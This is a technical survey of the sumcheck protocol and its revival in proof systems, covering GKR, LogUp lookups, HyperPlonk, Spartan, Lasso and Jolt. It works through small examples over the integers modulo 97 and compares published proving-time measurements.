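# The return of sumcheck in proof systems, and GKR-based provers for machine learning since 2023

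## How sumcheck works and why it fell out of use

In cryptography, a proof system is a protocol that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that the result of a computation is correct without the verifier having to repeat it. Proof systems have been used mainly in blockchains so far, where many machines must accept what one machine computed. Researchers have also applied them to neural networks. A company that runs a model on its own servers could prove to a customer that this model, with these weights, produced a given answer, without revealing the weights.

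Sumcheck, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1990, is the interactive protocol inside many of these systems. It reduces a claim about the sum of a polynomial over all 0/1 inputs to a claim about the polynomial's value at one random point. A polynomial in 40 variables has 2⁴⁰ such inputs, about a trillion, but the verifier needs only 40 short rounds and a single evaluation. Theorists adopted the protocol immediately, but most people who built practical proof systems did not use it until about 2022, largely because its proofs were longer than those of its rivals.

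### Two rounds on four numbers

All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field, for instance the whole numbers modulo a prime, where sums and products wrap round. Take the prime 97, so that 98 counts as 1, and a table of four numbers with two bits as the index:

f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 1, f(1,0) = 4, f(1,1) = 1.

The prover claims that the four add up to 9. The protocol needs a polynomial, which has values away from the four corners as well, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most one in each variable passes through these four values:

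f(X,Y) = 3 + X − 2Y − XY.

Every table of 2ᵛ numbers has exactly one multilinear extension, a polynomial in v variables that has degree at most one in each variable and matches the table on all 0/1 inputs. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) gives the short textbook proof of uniqueness. If two such polynomials matched the table, their difference would be zero on all 0/1 inputs. Suppose the difference still had terms, and take one with the fewest variables. Setting those variables to 1 and all others to 0 leaves only that term, so the difference is not zero at that input, which is a contradiction.

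In the first round the prover leaves X free and sums over Y. Since f(X,0) = 3 + X and f(X,1) = 1, the prover sends 4 + X. The verifier checks that this polynomial has degree at most one and that its values at 0 and 1, 4 and 5, add up to the claimed 9. The verifier then draws a random challenge, say 10. At X = 10 the polynomial equals 14, so the claim about four numbers becomes a claim about two, that f(10,0) and f(10,1) add up to 14.

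In the second round the prover sends f(10,Y) = 13 − 12Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 13 and 1, which sum to 14. The verifier draws 5 and evaluates the prover's polynomial there, getting 13 − 60 = −47, which is 50 modulo 97. It then evaluates f itself at (10,5) and gets 3 + 10 − 10 − 50 = −47, which is also 50, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims 10 instead of 9. The honest message 4 + X would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 4 + 2X, whose values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 6 and add up to 10. Two different lines cross at most once, and these cross at X = 0. Unless the verifier happens to draw 0, the prover carries a false claim into the next round. At challenge 10, the false line gives 24, but the true sum is 14. The prover must then send another false line, such as 13 − 2Y, which passes the check (13 + 11 = 24) and meets the true line 13 − 12Y only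 at Y = 0. At challenge 5, the false line gives 3 but the polynomial gives 50, so the verifier rejects.

A cheating prover therefore needs a lucky draw in at least one round. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, so over v rounds, one for each variable, the chance of a lucky draw is at most v·d/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. This is the protocol's soundness bound. A protocol is sound if the verifier has only a negligible chance of accepting a false statement, and the bound in the example, 2/97 or about 2 per cent, is far too high. In a field of about 2²⁵⁶ elements, a common choice, a polynomial of degree 3 in 40 variables leaves a chance below 2⁻²⁴⁹. Some systems compute modulo a much smaller prime, such as 2³¹ − 1, because the arithmetic is faster. They draw the challenges from a larger extension field, as *Understanding GKR*, a tutorial from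 the blockchain engineering firm ChainSafe, explains.

The prover's work is modest too. After each challenge r, the prover merges the table's entries in pairs, replacing a and b with (1 − r)·a + r·b. With r = 10, the entries 3 and 4 become 13, and the entries 1 and 1 become 1. These are the two values used to compute the second message. The table halves every round, so the prover's total work is within a constant factor of the work of adding up the original numbers.

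### From a conversation to a proof

The last check needs the value of f at a random point. If the table is public and small enough, the verifier can compute that value itself. If the table holds a private input or billions of model weights, the prover has to supply the value and prove that it is correct. To do this, the prover makes a polynomial commitment at the start, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the polynomial that later allows a proof of its value at any chosen point. The commitment must come before the challenges, because a prover who could still choose f after seeing the point (10,5) would pick one that passes the check.

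Commitments take a lot of computation. According to *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (Papini and Haböck, 2023), committing to one number in a scheme built on elliptic curves takes as much computation as several hundred field multiplications and additions. Much of the later competition between proof systems was over reducing how many numbers the prover has to commit to.

Interaction is also inconvenient, because a prover would have to repeat it with every verifier. The Fiat-Shamir transform removes it. The prover computes each challenge by hashing the statement and all messages so far, and anyone can recompute the hashes afterwards. Here too, the prover must fix each message before learning the challenge that follows. If the prover in the example knew in advance that the first challenge would be 10, it could support the false sum 10 with the message 76 + 52X, whose values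 at 0 and 1 add up to 10 modulo 97 and which matches the true polynomial's value of 14 at X = 10. It could then compute every later message honestly. Including the message in the hash blocks this, since any change to the message changes the challenge.

Hashing also calls for a larger security margin, because a cheating prover who would get only a few attempts against a live verifier can instead make as many private attempts as they can afford. In his textbook, Thaler cites a 2020 computation of almost 2⁶⁴ hashes that cost $45,000, and recommends a margin well above 80 bits for the underlying protocol. The security argument also treats the hash function as perfectly random. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed that a practical attack can exploit the difference between this ideal and a concrete hash function, in their case against a standard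 protocol in the sumcheck family.

A commitment scheme, an interactive protocol and the Fiat-Shamir transform together make a SNARK, a short, non-interactive proof that someone did a computation correctly. A SNARK need not keep anything secret. A zkSNARK is a SNARK that is also zero-knowledge, meaning that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Plain sumcheck lacks this property, which *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) attributes to the partial sums. From the message 4 + X, for example, the verifier learned that the first two table entries add up to 4 and the last two to 5. To hide these sums, the prover usually commits to a random polynomial of the same shape, called a mask, and announces its sum. The verifier then picks a random number, and the two run sumcheck on f plus the mask multiplied by that number. A company that wants to keep its model's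 weights private needs zero knowledge, but the name "zkML", for proofs of machine-learning computations, often covers systems without it.

### Turning a computation into a sum

Few people want to know the sum of a table. The craft lies in rewriting other questions as sums.

The simplest rewriting is the zerocheck. Suppose a long table has columns a, b and c, and the prover claims that a·b − c = 0 in every row. A zero sum over all rows would not prove this, since an error of 1 in one row could cancel an error of −1 in another. So the verifier picks a random point r, and the two parties run sumcheck on the sum of the errors a·b − c, with the error in each row x multiplied by a weight eq(r,x), the product over all coordinates of rᵢxᵢ + (1 − rᵢ)(1 − xᵢ). This weighted sum is the multilinear extension of the row errors, evaluated at r. The extension is zero everywhere if all the errors are zero,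 and otherwise it is zero at only a few points. *Sumcheck, MLEs and GKR* (Bloemen, 2024) gives the derivation.

The GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008, is suited to computations with many steps. It treats a computation as a layered circuit of additions and multiplications and checks it from output to input. Let Wᵢ be the multilinear extension of the values in layer i, with the output as layer 0. Each value in layer i is the sum or product of two values in layer i+1, so Wᵢ(z) is a sum, over all pairs of gates b and c in layer i+1, of add(z,b,c)·(Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + mult(z,b,c)·Wᵢ₊₁(b)·Wᵢ₊₁(c). Here add and mult extend tables of the circuit's wiring, which hold a 1 where gate z adds or multiplies b and c, respectively, and a 0 elsewhere. The prover sends the output, and the verifier evaluates its extension at a random point, which yields a claim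 about W₀. One sumcheck reduces that to claims about W₁ at two points, which the verifier merges into one using random weights. Further sumchecks repeat this for each layer down to the input, which the verifier reads directly or checks against a commitment. The prover never commits to the layers between. The verifier must evaluate the wiring polynomials, which is quick for circuits with a repetitive layout but requires extensive preparation for others.

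Matrix products, the bulk of the arithmetic in a neural network, allow something better than a circuit. Write C = A·B for n × n matrices, index rows and columns by bits, and let A, B and C also stand for the multilinear extensions. Then for any points r and s

C(r,s) = Σₖ A(r,k)·B(k,s),

where k runs over all 0/1 strings of length log₂ n. When r and s are themselves 0/1 strings, this is the schoolbook rule for one entry of the product. Both sides are multilinear in r and s, and since a table has only one multilinear extension, they agree at every other point as well.

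For example, let A have the rows (1,2) and (3,4), and B the rows (5,6) and (7,8), so that C has the rows (19,22) and (43,50). The extensions are A(x,k) = 1 + 2x + k, B(k,y) = 5 + 2k + y and C(x,y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. At r = 2 and s = 3, C gives 100, which is 3 modulo 97. The sum A(2,0)·B(0,3) + A(2,1)·B(1,3) is 5·8 + 6·10, also 100. The check took two multiplications, compared with eight for the full product, and a wrong entry anywhere in C would have changed C(r,s) at almost every choice of r and s.

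At n = 4,096, the schoolbook method needs about 69 billion multiplications, and a circuit would contain a gate for each of them. The sum for C(r,s) has only 4,096 terms, and sumcheck verifies it in 12 rounds with three numbers each. The prover can compute C by any method. Its extra work is proportional to n² and consists mostly of collapsing A into the single row A(r,·) and B into the single column B(·,s). *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) introduced this protocol, and the later textbook puts the slowdown at a fraction of a percent. That figure applies to matrices over a finite field, and a GPU multiplying ordinary floating-point matrices is a much faster baseline.

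An older test, by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977, takes just as little computation. The verifier picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. But the verifier needs all of C to do this. With sumcheck, the prover can keep C, which in a deep network is only an intermediate result passed to the next layer.

Rounding, comparisons and exponentials are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these a system fixes a table of permitted values in advance, and the prover shows that every value in the computation occurs in the table. Such a proof is a lookup argument. The one that most sumcheck systems for neural networks build on is LogUp, from Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*. All values aᵢ lie in the table of entries tⱼ exactly when there are multiplicities mⱼ with

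Σᵢ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ).

Take the table 5, 7, 9 and the values 7, 9, 7, 7. The multiplicities are 0, 3 and 1, and the identity reads

1/(X−7) + 1/(X−9) + 1/(X−7) + 1/(X−7) = 0/(X−5) + 3/(X−7) + 1/(X−9).

The prover commits to the values and the multiplicities, and the verifier then picks X at random. At X = 10, the left side is 1/3 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2 and the right side is 3/3 + 1 = 2. (Division also works modulo 97: 1/3 is 65, because 3·65 = 195, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 97.) If one of the values were 8, the left side would contain 1/(X−8), and no choice of multiplicities on the right could produce that term.

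The check would miss the forbidden 8 if it occurred 97 times, because its fractions would add up to 97/(X−8), which is zero modulo 97. Haböck's theorem therefore requires the field's characteristic, the prime that equals zero in the field, to be greater than the number of lookups. Eagen and Haböck (2024) later found a way around this restriction, which made the method usable in binary fields, where 1 + 1 = 0.

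Basic LogUp requires the prover to commit to a helper column of reciprocals for every column of values. Papini and Haböck removed these helper columns in LogUp-GKR. They store each fraction as a numerator and a denominator, and add the fractions in a binary tree using a/b + c/d = (ad + cb)/(bd). This tree is a layered circuit of additions and multiplications, so GKR can prove it, and the only extra column the prover must commit to is the one for multiplicities. By their operation count, field arithmetic roughly doubles, from 19 multiplications per looked-up value to 43. They predicted, from theory rather than measurement, that the reduced commitment work would still make the prover at least 10 times faster with elliptic-curve schemes and 2 to 10 times faster with hash-based ones.

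### Why builders chose other polynomials

Sumcheck was famous from the start for its theoretical consequences. Within months, Adi Shamir used its ideas to prove IP = PSPACE, the theorem that every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory has an interactive proof. The provers in these theorems were far too slow to use in practice. Thaler estimated that a direct implementation would have taken trillions of years even for very short computations.

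In 2008, GKR reduced the prover's time from exponential to polynomial, though a naive implementation still took time roughly proportional to S³, where S is the circuit size. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S·log S in 2012. A year later Thaler reached time proportional to S for circuits with regular wiring, and by 2019 others had extended the result to all layered circuits. Thaler's 2013 program ran 200 to 250 times faster than its predecessor and less than 10 times slower than a C++ program that evaluates the same circuit. This comparison favors the prover, because ordinary code does not have to be expressed as a circuit. Even so, prover time was no longer a good reason to avoid sumcheck for suitable computations.

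Yet the proof systems that were deployed did not use sumcheck. Filecoin adopted Groth16, which dates from 2016, and since 2020 zkSync has used Plonk, which dates from 2019. Both systems encode a computation in polynomials of a single variable, and their central test relies on divisibility. A polynomial p(X) is zero at every point of a chosen set exactly when it is a multiple of the product of (X − u) over all u in the set. The prover commits to the quotient, and the verifier checks at one point that p(X) equals the quotient times that product. Polynomials in several variables have no such divisibility rule, as the ZKDL Camp lecture slides point out, so sumcheck is used for them instead.

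Using polynomials in a single variable allows proofs whose length does not grow with the computation. A Groth16 proof consists of three elements of an elliptic-curve group, and a proof from Marlin, a close relative of Plonk, is about four times as long. Sumcheck needs a message for every variable, so its proofs grow at least logarithmically with the size of the computation. This was a serious handicap on blockchains, where the network stores every proof indefinitely and every participant may have to check it.

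Short proofs require more work from the prover. Computing the quotient takes fast Fourier transforms (FFTs) over vectors as long as the computation. For length n, this takes on the order of n·log n operations, uses a lot of memory, and is hard to split across machines. Plonk-style systems also commit to many polynomials, often ten or more, where a sumcheck-based prover can manage with one. Thaler estimates that together these differences increase the prover's time and memory by one or more orders of magnitude in many cases. The shortest proofs also depend on a trusted setup, a ceremony that produces a secret that anyone who kept it could use to forge proofs. Users could accept these drawbacks when the statements were small, such as the validity of a payment, but they are harder to accept for computations with billions of multiplications.

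In March 2020 Thaler complained in a note for ZKProof, an initiative to standardise zero-knowledge proofs, that sumcheck was "a bit under-appreciated". He guessed that this was because its proofs are logarithmic in length and because sumcheck alone gives neither zero knowledge nor a proof shorter than the prover's private data. Hyrax, Libra, Virgo and Spartan had already solved both of the latter problems by combining sumcheck with commitments. Proof length mattered much less once recursion became practical, because a prover can produce a long proof quickly, then use Groth16 to prove that the long proof passes its check, and send only the short Groth16 proof to the blockchain. Bloemen, writing after the wave of new systems in 2023, also suspected that proof size had put implementers off, and said they returned mainly because of the linear-time prover.

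*Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, November 2025) argues that fast SNARKs use sumcheck to reduce the work in the prover's two main tasks, committing to data and proving that the data is well-formed. Thaler calls the survey opinionated and works at a16z crypto, which develops the sumcheck-based system Jolt, so the argument should be checked against measurements from running systems. HyperPlonk was the first system to offer sumcheck to Plonk's users, keeping Plonk's constraints but removing the Fourier transform.

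## HyperPlonk: removing the Fourier transform from Plonk

Plonk, which Ariel Gabizon, Zachary Williamson and Oana Ciobotaru published in 2019, represents a computation as a table with one row per gate. Each row holds the gate's left input, right input and output. The computation is valid if every row obeys its gate's rule and all cells on the same wire hold the same value. Plonk expresses the wiring condition as a permutation that moves each value to the next cell on its wire and must leave the table unchanged. Circuit designers can also define custom gates, such as one that performs a whole step of a cipher, which shortens the table. *HyperPlonk* (Chen, Bünz and colleagues, 2023) kept this format and replaced the method for checking it.

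### A circuit with four gates

In their slides, Chen, Boneh and colleagues illustrate the format with a circuit for (a + b)·(b + c) + (b + c). For the inputs 5, 6 and 1 the result is 84, and the table looks like this:

| Gate | Type | Left | Right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | add | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | add | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | multiply | 11 | 7 | 77 |
| 3 | add | 77 | 7 | 84 |

A further column S, the selector, holds 1 for an addition and 0 for a multiplication. Every row must then satisfy

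S·(L + R) + (1 − S)·L·R − O = 0.

The selector and the wiring belong to the circuit and stay the same for all inputs, so a preprocessing step commits to them once.

Plonk turns each column into a polynomial in one variable. It assigns the rows to the powers of a number ω whose fourth power is 1. Modulo 97, ω can be 22, which assigns the four rows to 1, 22, 96 and 75. The prover uses an FFT to compute each polynomial's coefficients from the column's values at these points. Substituting these polynomials into the gate rule gives a polynomial of higher degree, which must be a multiple of X⁴ − 1, and computing the quotient requires more, larger FFTs. According to Chen and colleagues, the FFTs become a significant part of the running time above about 2²⁰ gates, because the rest of the prover's work grows only in proportion to the circuit's size.

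HyperPlonk instead assigns the rows to 0/1 strings, here 00, 01, 10 and 11. The values on all such strings determine a multilinear polynomial, so the prover doesn't need to interpolate. The prover commits to all three columns as one polynomial, with two extra bits to select the column.

A zerocheck tests the gate rule in all rows at once. Suppose a cheating prover wants the result to be 85 and writes 85 in the last cell. The row errors are then 0, 0, 0 and −1. If the verifier's random point is (2,3), the last row has weight 2·3 = 6, so the weighted sum of the errors is −6, or 91 modulo 97. The prover would have to convince the verifier in the sumcheck that this sum is 0.

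**The wiring.** The prover could try 78 + 7 = 85 in the last row instead, which satisfies every gate. But the left input of gate 3 is supposed to be the output of gate 2, which is 77. Number the cells from 0 to 11, column by column, so that these two are cells 3 and 10, and let σ be the permutation that swaps them and rotates the cells on each of the other wires. Once the prover has committed to the table, the verifier draws random numbers β and γ. Each cell x with value M(x) contributes the fraction

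(γ + M(x) + β·x) / (γ + M(x) + β·σ(x)),

and the product of all the fractions must be 1. In an honest table, cells 3 and 10 both hold 77, and the numerator of each fraction cancels the denominator of the other. With 78 in cell 3, β = 2 and γ = 10, the numerators are 94 and 107 and the denominators 108 and 93. The products are 10,058 and 10,044, which differ modulo 97 as well. Since the other wires still cancel, the total is not 1.

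To prove the product, the prover arranges the fractions as the leaves of a binary tree, where each inner node is the product of its two children. It commits to the whole tree as one polynomial, and another zerocheck confirms all the nodes. Chen and colleagues took this construction from Quarks, a 2020 system by Srinath Setty and Jonathan Lee. Plonk instead keeps a running product from row to row, which works because multiplying a point by ω gives the next one, but the 0/1 strings have no such simple successor. Plookup, the lookup argument common in Plonk systems, also needs an order because it compares neighboring entries of a sorted list, so Chen and colleagues had to build an artificial one from multiplication in a binary field. LogUp avoids the problem because a sum of fractions is the same in any order.

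The sumchecks end with claims about the values of committed polynomials at random points, 14 or more according to the slides. Proving each claim separately would take a lot of computation, so HyperPlonk combines them with one more sumcheck. This works because a value fᵢ(zᵢ) of a multilinear polynomial is itself the sum of fᵢ(b)·eq(b,zᵢ) over all 0/1 strings b. The verifier draws random weights for the claims, and the sumcheck reduces their weighted total to a single evaluation at a single point. Commitments based on elliptic curves can be added together, so the verifier can compute the commitment to the combined polynomial without the prover's help, and the prover supplies one opening proof. For k polynomials with n values each, this takes on the order of k·n field operations, compared with k²·n·log n for the best earlier method.

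### Where the savings come from

An FFT on n values makes about log₂ n passes over all of them, or 20 passes for a table of a million rows. Sumcheck halves the table after each round, so all its rounds together amount to less than two full passes. The prover's work for s gates therefore falls from order s·log s to order s. HyperPlonk's prover still has to commit to the table, and this count treats an elliptic-curve operation as a single step, though it takes far longer than a field multiplication. Baweja, Mishra and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer the term "cryptographic linear time" in *Scribe*.

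The saving is larger for complicated gates. If a custom gate computes a polynomial of degree d, Plonk's quotient has on the order of d·s coefficients, and the prover must commit to all of them. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at about degree 8. HyperPlonk has no quotient, so a higher degree lengthens only the prover's log₂ s sumcheck messages. The prover sends a short commitment to each message instead of its coefficients, which brings the total to about s + d·log s curve operations. Ignoring constant factors, 2²⁰ gates of degree 32 require about 1.05 million curve operations in HyperPlonk, compared with 33.6 million in Plonk. The field arithmetic still grows with the number of steps needed to evaluate the gate.

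Chen and colleagues found that raising the gate degree from 2 to 32 increased the prover's time by only 30 per cent. An expressive gate can easily save more time than this by reducing the number of rows. For example, adding two points on an elliptic curve takes two rows with gates of degree 5, but may take more than ten in a naive circuit.

### What Spartan had already done

*Spartan*, published in 2019 by Srinath Setty of Microsoft Research, had already replaced the FFT with sumcheck in a general-purpose SNARK. Spartan later became a component of Jolt. It uses a different format from Plonk's, the rank-1 constraint system (R1CS), in which each constraint requires the product of two weighted sums of the variables to equal a third weighted sum. Spartan encodes all the constraints in one polynomial of degree 3 and applies sumcheck to it.

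The verifier has to evaluate polynomials that describe the circuit, which takes as long as reading the circuit. To avoid repeating this work, Setty had the verifier read the circuit once and keep a short commitment. For every later proof, the prover supplies the evaluations and proves that they match the commitment. Because the matrices of an R1CS are mostly zeros, Setty also devised a commitment method in which the amount of work depends only on the nonzero entries. In tests with up to 2²⁰ constraints, Spartan's prover was 36 to 152 times faster than those of other systems without a trusted setup, and twice as fast as the best system with one.

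Linear proving time predates HyperPlonk. HyperPlonk's advance was to combine it with custom gates and lookups, which R1CS lacks, and with much shorter proofs. At 2²⁰ constraints, Chen and colleagues report proofs of 4.7 KB for HyperPlonk and 40 KB for Spartan. Part of this difference comes from the commitment scheme, because HyperPlonk's short proofs depend on a trusted setup and Spartan's main version doesn't need one.

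### Measurements

Chen and colleagues ran their Rust program on an Amazon server with 64 AMD EPYC cores and 128 GB of memory. They compared it with Jellyfish, an optimized Plonk implementation from Espresso Systems, where three of HyperPlonk's four authors worked, and with Ark-Spartan, a version of Spartan adapted to the same elliptic-curve library. They used mock circuits of the sizes that published applications require. The table gives the proving times.

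| Application | Plonk rows | R1CS constraints | Ark-Spartan | Jellyfish | HyperPlonk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue hash | 144 | 288 | 0.42 s | 0.04 s | 0.09 s |
| Knowledge of an exponent | 783 | 3,315 | 0.90 s | 0.06 s | 0.11 s |
| Zcash payment | 2¹⁵ | 2¹⁷ | 8.3 s | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
| Zexe recursive circuit | 2¹⁷ | 2²² | 6 min | 13.1 s | 5.1 s |
| Batch of 50 private payments | 2²⁰ | 2²⁵ | 39 min | 110 s | 38.2 s |

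HyperPlonk was slower than Jellyfish on the two smallest circuits, overtook it at about 2¹⁴ rows, and was 2.9 times faster at 2²⁰. For a circuit of 2²⁷ rows that proves the execution of Ethereum programs, the paper extrapolated a proving time of 25 minutes, compared with an hour for Jellyfish. The implementation did not yet support lookups, which the larger applications need, but the paper predicted that they would slow it down only slightly.

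HyperPlonk's lead over Spartan, about 60-fold in the last row, is due more to the constraint format than to the protocol. The batch of payments needs 32 times as many R1CS constraints as Plonk rows, and with equal numbers of constraints HyperPlonk was only slightly faster. Ark-Spartan also made poor use of the 64 cores.

Baweja and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania later ran the HyperPlonk code themselves as the baseline for Scribe, a variant that keeps its working data on disk. Scribe took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as HyperPlonk and proved a circuit of 2²⁸ gates in an hour and a half with less than 750 MB of memory. Their tests confirm that the HyperPlonk code runs and that its running time grows as expected, but they did not repeat the comparison with Jellyfish. They tried two other industrial systems, Halo2 and Plonky2, but dropped them because neither could handle the large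 circuits.

### The price

For a circuit of s addition and multiplication gates, a HyperPlonk proof takes 176·log₂ s + 1,168 bytes, or 4.7 KB at 2²⁰ gates and 5.5 KB at 2²⁵. Chen and colleagues give about 400 bytes for Plonk. HyperPlonk's verifier also does more work, because the number of pairings (a slow elliptic-curve operation) needed to check an opening grows in proportion to log s, while Plonk needs a fixed number. Hash-based commitments would remove the trusted setup, but a single opening proof for 2²⁵ values would take about 250 KB, compared with 0.8 KB for the elliptic-curve scheme.

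Memory is a more serious limit for large computations. The prover holds the whole table and the tree of products in memory. Baweja and colleagues report that proving the SHA-256 hash of 10 KB of data took more than 16 GB of memory. On an iPhone 13 Pro Max, HyperPlonk ran out of memory at 2¹⁹ gates.

HyperPlonk's security guarantees also have limits. A cheating prover's chance of passing the wiring check grows with the number of cells. The chance is negligible in a field of about 2²⁵⁵ elements, but it would be roughly one in 2,000 with a million cells and challenges from a field of 2³¹ elements. In a revision of the paper, Chen and colleagues added a second wiring check for small fields, though its prover needs more than linear time. Libert pointed out in *Simulation-Extractable KZG Polynomial Commitments and Applications to HyperPlonk* (2024) that the existing security proof covered only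 a prover working in isolation. Many applications also need protection against an attacker who tries to adapt other people's proofs, and Libert constructed a version of HyperPlonk that provides it.

### Use since 2023

Chen and colleagues said in their slides that the Ethereum Foundation and Scroll, a company that runs a blockchain on top of Ethereum, were developing HyperPlonk for future proofs of Ethereum programs. More recent work mainly uses it as a baseline and a starting point. Researchers have built Scribe, designed special-purpose chips for HyperPlonk, and developed versions that spread the prover over many machines. The research notes *Zero-knowledge proofs for Aptos Keyless*, on a service that lets people control a blockchain account through an ordinary web login, list HyperPlonk among the options under study. For that service, the main obstacle to proving on the user's own device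 is the setup data, which grows with the circuit, and the circuit has about 6.4 million additions and multiplications.

With the FFT removed, the next bottleneck was committing to polynomials and opening them. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates on a 2021 MacBook Pro, this took two thirds of HyperPlonk's proving time, while the gate and wiring checks together took about 30 per cent. Part of that two thirds was field arithmetic in the batching sumcheck, which Chen and colleagues thought they could reduce. The rest was elliptic-curve work, which a faster sumcheck does not reduce, so the prover has to commit to fewer or smaller values.

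## Lasso and Jolt: proving programs by table lookup

With elliptic-curve commitments, the prover's work depends on the size of the numbers it commits to as well as how many there are. Thaler's rule of thumb, in a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments*, is that a number of up to 20 bits takes about one curve operation, a number of 20 to 40 bits takes two, and so on. A random 256-bit number therefore takes about 13. Plonk's prover commits to 11 numbers per gate. Thaler writes in *A new era in SNARK design* that eight of them are random, so a single addition or multiplication takes more than 100 curve operations.

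In 2023 Srinath Setty, Justin Thaler and Riad Wahby published Lasso, a lookup argument whose prover commits to few numbers, nearly all of them small. It works even for tables far too large to write down. Arun, Setty and Thaler used such tables in Jolt to prove that a processor had run a program correctly.

### Splitting a table of 2¹²⁸ entries

A table that lists the bitwise AND of every pair of 64-bit words has 2¹²⁸ entries. LogUp can't handle a table this large because its prover commits to a multiplicity for every entry.

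But AND treats each bit separately. The prover can cut both words into eight bytes, look up each pair of bytes in a subtable with 2¹⁶ = 65,536 entries, and put the results back together:

x AND y = Σᵢ 2⁸ⁱ·(xᵢ AND yᵢ), for i from 0 to 7.

For example, 1,000 consists of the bytes 3 and 232, and 700 of the bytes 2 and 188. The table gives 3 AND 2 = 2 and 232 AND 188 = 168, so 1,000 AND 700 is 2·256 + 168 = 680. A sumcheck over all the lookups confirms that the prover combined the bytes correctly.

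The prover must also show that each byte result really comes from the subtable. Lasso does this with a counter for every entry. Each read takes the entry's address, value and counter, and writes the same address and value back with the counter raised by one. Take the table for single bits, in which the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11 hold 0, 0, 0 and 1, and read 11, then 01, then 11 again:

| | Triples of address, value and counter |
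|---|---|
| Initial table | (00,0,0), (01,0,0), (10,0,0), (11,1,0) |
| Reads | (11,1,0), (01,0,0), (11,1,1) |
| Write-backs | (11,1,1), (01,0,1), (11,1,2) |
| Final table | (00,0,0), (01,0,1), (10,0,0), (11,1,2) |

The initial table and the write-backs together contain the same seven triples as the reads and the final table. If the prover claimed that 0 AND 1 is 1, the reads would include (01,1,0). That triple is not in the initial table, and it can't be a write-back because every write-back has a counter of at least 1, so the two lists would differ. To compare the lists, the verifier draws random numbers that turn each triple into one field element, and the prover shows that the product of the elements is the same for both lists, much as in HyperPlonk's wiring check.

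For each 64-bit AND, the prover commits to eight addresses of 16 bits, eight results of 8 bits and eight counters, 24 small numbers in all. It also commits once to the final counters of the eight subtables, which are 524,288 numbers. For a million ANDs, the prover therefore commits to about 24.5 million small numbers. The prover doesn't have to commit to the subtable, because the verifier can compute its multilinear extension at any point as Σ 2ⁱ·xᵢ·yᵢ over the eight bit positions.

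Other operations split up less obviously. Whether x is less than y depends on the highest byte in which they differ. With one subtable for "less than" and another for "equal", the answer is a sum of eight products, one for each byte that could decide the comparison. A table of random numbers has no such structure, so the prover would have to process it in full. ChainCatcher's translation of the 2023 announcement puts the speedup over earlier lookup arguments at 20 times or more in some settings, with a factor of 2 to 4 due to fewer committed values.

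### One step of a processor

Jolt is a zkVM, a proof system that proves an ordinary program ran correctly on a virtual processor. A developer writes the program in a language such as Rust and compiles it for RISC-V, an open instruction set. Engineers of earlier zkVMs wrote constraints by hand for every instruction, but in Jolt they only need to specify a table of each instruction's results and how to split that table into smaller ones.

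Suppose the next instruction is to AND registers 1 and 2 and store the result in register 3. The prover first looks up the instruction in a table that contains the program. It then reads the two registers and shows that each value is the one most recently written there. For this, Jolt uses a method from Spice (a 2018 system by Setty and others) that resembles Lasso's counters but allows the values to change. A Lasso lookup supplies the result of the AND. About 60 constraints, the same at every step, tie the parts together, for example by requiring that the values in the lookup are the ones from the registers. Spartan proves these constraints.

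According to a16z crypto's *FAQ on Jolt’s initial implementation*, the prover spent about a quarter of its time on instruction lookups, a quarter on memory and half on constraints. Thaler counted about 100 curve operations per step, about as many as Plonk needs for one gate. Although Jolt was called a zkVM, the first version was not zero-knowledge, because its simplified commitment scheme did not hide the data.

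### The dispute over speed

When a16z crypto released Jolt's code in 2024, Thaler reported that on CPUs it was about six times as fast as RISC Zero and up to twice as fast as SP1, two other zkVMs for RISC-V. On an M3 Max laptop, it proved 9,000 processor steps per second with one thread and 90,000 with 16. Proving was still about 500,000 times slower than running the program on the same laptop. Thaler thought this slowdown would have to fall to about 10,000 times before zkVMs could fulfil their promise for blockchains.

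The argument began before the release, in August 2023, when StarkWare, whose systems use hash-based commitments, said these were 50 times faster than curve-based ones, even for small values. According to a16z crypto, StarkWare later lowered the figure to 10. Thaler replied that the comparison covered only the time to commit to a given amount of data. Jolt committed to about 1,200 bits per step and RISC Zero to more than 8,500. That sevenfold difference alone would not offset a tenfold disadvantage. But committing to less data also leaves less to prove, and commitments took up only a fifth of Jolt's proving time.

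The comparison with SP1 was less clear. Neither system could yet use recursion to combine the proofs for a long run into one short proof. SP1 split the run into chunks of 2¹⁹ steps and produced a proof of more than 500 KB for each, so a run of over ten million steps could require dozens of megabytes of proof. Jolt's proofs were 3 to 10 MB, but its prover used about five times as much memory. Jolt was more than three times as fast when SP1 used a single chunk, and its lead shrank as SP1 worked on more chunks in parallel.

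Recursion would also have slowed Jolt. In *Jolt-b*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2024) replaced the curve-based commitments with hash-based ones that are easier to check inside another proof, which made the prover 2.47 times slower. This slowdown exceeds the lead over SP1 that Thaler had reported, although Thaler expected a different method, folding, to add much less overhead.

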